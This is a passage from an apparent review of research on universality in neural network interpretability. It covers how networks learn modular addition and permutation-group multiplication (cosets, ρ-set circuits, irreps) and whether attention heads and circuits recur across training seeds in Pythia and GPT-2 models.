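The proposed algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. You can identify a number below 91 from its remainders on division by 7 and 13. For example, only 10 has remainders of 3 and 10. A prime modulus can't be split into smaller factors like this, but a neuron of a given frequency is active only for a range of answers that lie close together after the renaming. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and a few together determine it.

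McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and the counts in trained networks also grew this way. For modulus 113, their theorem implies that with four random frequencies, the right answer has at least a 50% chance of outscoring every other answer by more than 0.4, where each frequency contributes at most 1 to the score. The 2023 transformers used a similar number of frequencies, three or four.

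This supports weak universality but leaves the case against strong universality unchanged, because the algorithm begins by choosing frequencies at random. McCracken and colleagues conjectured that the algorithm extends to all groups, but their experiments covered only cyclic groups.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, then tested the Clock and Pizza distinction directly. They trained 703 one-hidden-layer networks of each of four designs on addition modulo 59, and another 100 seeds of each design at depths of one to three layers. For each frequency, they examined the shape formed by the inputs to all the neurons that used it, across the 3,481 pairs of numbers.

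Both kinds of transformer and a simple network that adds its two inputs produced the same flat disc, so the neurons in the supposed Clocks were arranged like those in Pizzas. A fourth design, which keeps the two inputs separate as the 2023 one-hidden-layer networks do, produced a torus (the surface of a ring). Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the torus and the disc as the same family of shapes, since flattening the torus in the right way gives the disc. They concluded that universality is possible again, because the best-known counterexample no longer holds. The strength of this conclusion depends on whether a shape and its flattened version count as the same solution.

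### Later tests on language models

Language models have no equivalent of the list of irreps, so researchers must compare trained models with one another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, pointed out that two circuits can match by performing the same function, forming at the same time, being in the same place, connecting to the same parts or having similar weights.

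Trott examined when and where one simple component forms, the attention head that attends to the previous word or word fragment. He used nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. Strong attention to the previous item emerged after about 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, and its growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size. The heads' positions varied much more. In the smallest model, for instance, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attended and did not test their function.

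Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared all the heads in 26 small GPT-like designs. They trained most designs 50 times and the largest, which were the size of GPT-2 small, five times. They matched each head in one model with the head in the same layer of another model whose attention patterns were most similar over 100 prompts. In an eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and their stability dropped more in deeper models. Training with AdamW, which applies weight decay, made heads in the deeper models noticeably more alike across seeds with almost no change in performance. Agreement between seeds therefore depends partly on architecture and training, as it does for the frequencies in modular addition.

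Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more stable than the heads. However, they measured the similarity of residual streams in a way that ignores rotations, and the similarity of heads in a way that doesn't. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, showed how much this can matter by comparing nine seeds of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model using sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity into simpler features. By a common measure, 98% of the features matched between seeds. Yet an autoencoder trained on one seed reconstructed another seed's activity worse than a constant guess would. Rotating one model's activity to line up with the other's almost completely fixed the reconstruction. So the same pair of models can seem to share nearly all their features or hardly any, depending on whether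 the comparison allows a rotation.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (November 2026), He, Wu and colleagues ran something close to the check that Chughtai and colleagues proposed. They studied the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their seeds. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate.

For each model, He and colleagues tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They replaced the heads' outputs on one prompt with their outputs on the other and checked whether the model switched to the other prompt's answer. They looked for the smallest set of heads that made the model switch more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and each of the five other models needed two. When they raised the threshold to 95%, some of those five needed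 two and others three. One model went from two to three and back during the second half of its training.

The differences between seeds are therefore real but small, and they depend on the threshold. Counting heads also doesn't show whether they do the same things. He and colleagues found more variation in 30 small recurrent networks (which read their input one item at a time) trained to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were perfectly accurate, but at the 90% threshold ten needed two hidden units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

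Results like these are hard to sort into "weak" and "strong", partly because researchers now define the terms differently. In a survey published the same month, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define weak universality as convergence on the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, even if models encode them differently. They define strong universality as convergence of the internal encodings themselves on a shared standard form. They consider the strong claim less well supported because most of the evidence comes from similarity scores that recent studies have found fragile. They also count recurring features and circuits as support for weak universality, whereas under the 2023 definitions, features and circuits that recur in every similarly trained model would be evidence for strong universality.

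## December 2023 to 2026: new accounts of the mechanism and of why networks differ

In December 2023, Stander and colleagues reported a different explanation for the same networks. They had repeated the one-hidden-layer experiments on S5 and S6, and they too found weights concentrated on a few irreps. But the only matrix multiplication they could find was for the sign irrep, and they concluded that the networks work with cosets. (The disagreement was friendly: Chughtai discussed the project with them, and Nanda told them not to hold back for fear of offending him.)

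### Multiplying with cosets

In S5, 24 reorderings leave the object in place 5 where it is. They form a subgroup with five cosets, each containing the reorderings that move that object to a particular place. Multiplying the subgroup from the other side instead groups the reorderings by where the object that ends up in place 5 came from.

For even and odd reorderings, the cosets of a and b determine the coset of ab. No other proper subgroup of S5 with more than one element has this property, so the networks need a way around it. Stander and colleagues illustrate it with a neuron that helps detect whether ab moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Suppose that b, which acts first, moves this object to place j, and that a moves the object in place k to place 1. Then ab moves the object from place 5 to place 1 exactly when j = k. The neuron adds these two inputs:

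| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left input, if k is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right input, if j is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is 2(j − k), which is zero only when j = k. The ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so the neuron outputs zero for 15 of the 25 combinations of j and k, and only five of those are matches. When it fires, however, ab certainly does not move the object from place 5 to place 1, and the network can favour candidates that also don't. A second neuron with both inputs reversed fires when j is less than k, so both neurons output zero only for a match. Similar neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and final place identify the product.

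This algorithm produces logits that look like characters. In effect, the network counts how many of these cosets contain both ab and the candidate c. This is the number of objects that ab and c move to the same place, which equals the number that abc⁻¹ leaves in place. That number is the character of the standard irrep plus one. A network that counted cosets perfectly would therefore produce logits that correlate perfectly with the character, without multiplying any matrices. Stander and colleagues proved that there is also a correlation for other families of subgroups whose cosets are tied to a single irrep. The logit correlations of 2023 are therefore not enough to determine which of the two algorithms a network uses.

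Their direct evidence came from 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6. For each neuron and every subgroup (S5 has 156 and S6 has 1,455), they divided the sum of the variances within the subgroup's cosets by the overall variance. A ratio near zero means the neuron's input is almost constant on each coset. The lowest ratio was below 1 for over 99.2% of neurons and below 10⁻⁶ for most of them. Removing the neurons with ratios of 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

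GCR gives no reason to expect this pattern or the one in the output weights. The output weights of neurons tied to the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, but there was almost no correlation between neurons tied to different but equivalent subgroups, even though these neurons often share an irrep.

### Interventions that another algorithm also passes

Stander and colleagues then altered the S5 networks in ways that should help or harm a coset circuit. Wu and colleagues later made the same changes to 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the identity and the whole group, so these networks can't be using coset circuits.

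| Change | S5 accuracy | S5 loss | Modulo 53 accuracy | Modulo 53 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97×10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Swap the left and right input tables | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of the left inputs | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 1.97×10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 3.69×10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
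| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

The S5 results fit the coset account well. Reversing both inputs preserves the cancellations, but reversing only one destroys them. Taking absolute values makes every neuron output zero only for a match, and the loss fell by a factor of about five million. Stander and colleagues considered this result especially hard to explain with GCR.

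But every change had a similar effect modulo 53. Wu and colleagues explain without cosets why the loss falls when the absolute value replaces ReLU. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the x terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons, so the replacement roughly doubles the logits. In a network that is already almost always right, this roughly squares the tiny loss, which accounts for most of the fall on S5. Passing all the interventions is only weak evidence for the coset account, although failing one would have been strong evidence against it.

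### Combining irreps and cosets

In October 2024, Wu and colleagues argued that both earlier accounts had described single neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. Their account uses ρ-sets, which are finite sets of vectors that the matrices of an irrep ρ permute. For example, the standard irrep of S5 has a ρ-set of five vectors spaced evenly around a sphere in four dimensions. Each vector corresponds to one of the five objects that S5 permutes, so reordering the objects reorders the vectors.

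With u and v for vectors in the ρ-set and w for one further fixed vector, the circuit gives candidate c this score:

score(c) = −Σ [uᵀρ(c)v] · ReLU[uᵀρ(a)w − wᵀρ(b)v]

The sum runs over all pairs (u, v), including pairs in which u and v are the same vector. In the simplest case each pair has its own neuron, and the formula gives all of that neuron's weights:

- uᵀρ(a)w is its left input, a single number for each a.
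- −wᵀρ(b)v is its right input, a single number for each b.
- −uᵀρ(c)v is its output weight for candidate c.

Stander and colleagues' example neuron has exactly this form, where ρ is the standard irrep, u is the vector for place 1, v is the vector for place 5, and w has the coordinates 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

To see why the circuit works, replace u with ρ(a)u and v with ρ(b⁻¹)v throughout. This only reorders the terms, because the matrices permute the ρ-set and the sum already includes every pair. The matrices for a and b then disappear from the ReLU:

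score(c) = −Σ [uᵀρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)v] · ReLU[wᵀ(u − v)]

The score now depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity when c = ab. The bracket is then uᵀv, which is largest when u = v. But the ReLU is zero for those pairs, so the largest penalties don't apply to the right answer. For the standard irrep, Wu and colleagues proved that the right answer gets the highest score whatever w is.

With the values of w from the example, the score is, up to a constant, minus the total number of places by which a⁻¹cb⁻¹ moves the five objects. The right answer scores 0, an answer wrong by a swap of neighbours scores −2, and one wrong by a swap of the first and last objects scores −8. Under GCR, all answers wrong by one swap would score the same.

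In this example, the standard character accounts for only about 53% of the variation in scores. That suggests a new reason why characters explained so little of the logits in the 2023 networks, an average of 54% for non-cyclic groups. Chughtai and colleagues had blamed imperfect multiplication, but a ρ-set circuit that works perfectly also produces scores that differ from characters. (The main S5 network fitted its characters better than a single circuit of this kind would. Perhaps it combined several with different values of w.)

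The ρ-set account also solves the problem of the number of neurons. The standard ρ-set has 25 pairs, so 25 neurons are enough, whereas multiplying the matrices entry by entry takes 256.

### Why the two earlier findings imply ρ-sets

Chughtai and colleagues had found that each neuron's weights combine the matrix entries of one irrep. Stander and colleagues had found that each neuron's inputs are constant on cosets. Neither property implies the other. The standard character combines entries of one irrep, but it peaks only at the identity, so it isn't constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element. Conversely, a function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several irreps.

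Wu and colleagues proved that an input with both properties must come from a ρ-set. If an input is constant on cosets, it depends only on where the group element g sends one fixed coset. We can therefore write it using the permutation representation on the cosets, which has one basis vector per coset. This representation splits into irreps, and only one of them, ρ, contributes because of the other property. The input therefore has the form wᵀρ(g)v, where v is the projection of a coset's basis vector onto the space of ρ. The group permutes these projections just as it permutes the cosets, so they form a ρ-set.

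This determines the form of a single input. The formula also relates a neuron's input weights to its output weights, includes the shared vector w, and specifies that the neurons cover every pair.

### Turning explanations into proofs of accuracy

Wu and colleagues tested the coset account and their own by turning each into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network. The program builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly and calculates the right answer's lead over the other answers. It then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead exceeds this limit, the real network must be right. The proof is short for the ρ-set account because the idealised logits depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so checking one pair of inputs gives the lead for all pairs.

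They ran both programs on 100 networks trained on S5. The ρ-set program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them and proved nothing for about half. The coset program proved nothing for any of them. The ρ-set program took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input.

Many of the ρ-set failures could be traced to w varying from neuron to neuron or to missing pairs of vectors. The networks in which w varied had higher losses and larger weights, so Wu and colleagues suspect that training had stopped at a poor solution. They say they understand only about half of their networks, even though all 100 had weights with both of the earlier properties.

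The coset program's failure is weaker evidence against the coset account than it may seem. The account leaves many weights unspecified, so the program has to rely on worst-case assumptions about them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made some of these assumptions more pessimistic than necessary. The result shows that the coset account is incomplete, but everything it does describe could still be true.

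### Why the standard irrep beats standard-sign

ρ-sets also give a reason why the networks in the 50 extra S5 runs of 2023 preferred the standard irrep to standard-sign. Under standard-sign, an odd reordering also reverses every vector, so a ρ-set that contains a vector must contain its negative too. The smallest ρ-set therefore has ten vectors instead of five, and a complete circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25. In a layer of 128 neurons, that is a large difference.

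The same count explains why the six-dimensional irrep never appeared. Its smallest ρ-set has 20 vectors, so a complete circuit would need 400 neurons. Wu and colleagues say that the 2023 frequencies follow the order of the smallest ρ-sets, but one five-dimensional irrep fits that order only loosely. It has a ρ-set of only six vectors and needs 36 neurons, yet it appeared about as rarely as standard-sign.

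### How training selects an irrep

None of this explains why gradient descent finds irreps in the first place. In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved that for any finite group each neuron settles on a single non-trivial irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different). (This is a different team from the He and colleagues who studied GPT-2 small.) Their theorem covers a simplified version of training:

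- Neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU.
- The network trains on the whole multiplication table, so there are no unseen pairs.
- The outputs stay so small that a simpler formula can stand in for the loss.
- Each neuron's weight vectors keep a fixed length and change only in direction, under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps).

A neuron has three weight vectors, one for each of the two inputs and one for the output. At the start of training, each vector contains a mixture of irreps. The part of one vector that belongs to a given irrep grows in proportion to the product of the matching parts of the other two. Because the vectors' lengths are fixed, growth in one irrep leaves less of the vector for the others. He et al. proved that every outcome other than a neuron with a single irrep is either unstable or reachable only from starting weights that have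 probability zero.

They also proved that the weights end up in the form wᵀρ(g)v, as in a ρ-set circuit, but v can be any vector. A typical vector in the standard irrep belongs to a ρ-set of 120 vectors and doesn't give values that are constant on cosets. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the small ρ-sets that Wu and colleagues found. The simpler loss is another limitation, since He and colleagues showed that training on it stays close to the real training path only for a limited time.

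For modular addition with an odd modulus, they proved that a neuron is equally likely to end up with any frequency. In a simplified case where the waves start in phase, the neuron ends up with the frequency that had the largest starting amplitude. This is consistent with the apparently random frequencies reported in 2023, but only for individual neurons. A wide enough network would contain every frequency whatever its seed, so for networks to differ, something else must limit how many frequencies remain after training.

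For groups with larger irreps, He and colleagues found in experiments on S4 that more neurons settled on higher-dimensional irreps. Their explanation is that an irrep of dimension d has d² matrix entries, so random starting weights contain more of a large irrep, and training amplifies this head start. The trend in 2023 was the reverse. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Chughtai and colleagues | He and colleagues |
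|---|---|---|
| Group | S5 | S4 |
| Activation | ReLU | Squaring |
| Training data | 40% of pairs | All pairs |
| Limit on weights | Weight decay | Fixed length |
| Width | 128 neurons | Wide enough to estimate proportions |
| What they counted | Networks that use an irrep | Neurons that settle on an irrep |

Any of these differences might account for the reversal. Width and weight decay seem the most likely causes, because a narrow network has too few neurons for the circuits of large irreps and weight decay penalizes large circuits, but this is conjecture. The difference in counting could also matter, since one irrep could take up most of the neurons in a few networks while another took up only a few neurons in every network.

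### The order in which networks learn irreps

In *Sequential Group Composition* (February 2026), Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues studied the order in which networks learn irreps. Their networks multiply a sequence of k group elements, and the task in the 2023 paper is the case k = 2. The weights start close to zero. Most neurons stay nearly inactive until a set of them suddenly grows and adds one irrep to the solution, so the loss falls in steps. The analysis assumes that neurons keep their irrep once they have grown, which experiments roughly confirm.

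Marchetti and colleagues proved that the next irrep to appear is the one with the highest value of

‖x̂[ρ]‖ᵏ⁺¹ / (Cd)^((k−1)/2)

Here ‖x̂[ρ]‖ measures how strongly the encoding of the group elements expresses the irrep ρ, d is the dimension of ρ, and C is 1 for real irreps and 2 for complex ones. Researchers can therefore change the order in which networks learn irreps by changing the encoding. If each element is an arbitrary symbol, as in 2023, all non-trivial irreps have the same strength and networks learn smaller ones first. For pairs of elements in S5, the formula gives 1 for sign, 0.50 for the four-dimensional irreps, 0.45 for the five-dimensional ones and 0.41 for the six-dimensional one. For sequences of five elements, the corresponding values are 1, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03. In experiments on the symmetries of a triangle, networks learned the sign irrep before the two-dimensional one,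 and the delay between them grew with sequence length.

This preference for small irreps may be compatible with the S4 result, although the two seem to conflict. He and colleagues derived the same advantage for pairs, where a neuron can reach a higher maximum value with a small irrep, but they found that few neurons started close enough to benefit. Small irreps could therefore attract fewer neurons and still appear first, because those neurons grow faster.

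Marchetti and colleagues call their result a "form of strong universality" and suggest that the 2023 experiments missed it because the effect is slight for pairs. However, their result concerns the order in which a network learns irreps, while strong universality in the 2023 sense concerns which features a trained network has. In their theory, a wide enough network eventually learns every irrep that its encoding expresses, so the seed doesn't affect which irreps it ends up with. They prove that 7,140 neurons are enough for pairs in S5, over 50 times as many as the 2023 networks had. The theory also can't explain the preference for standard over standard-sign, because the two have equal values under the 2023 encoding and the theorem assumes no ties.
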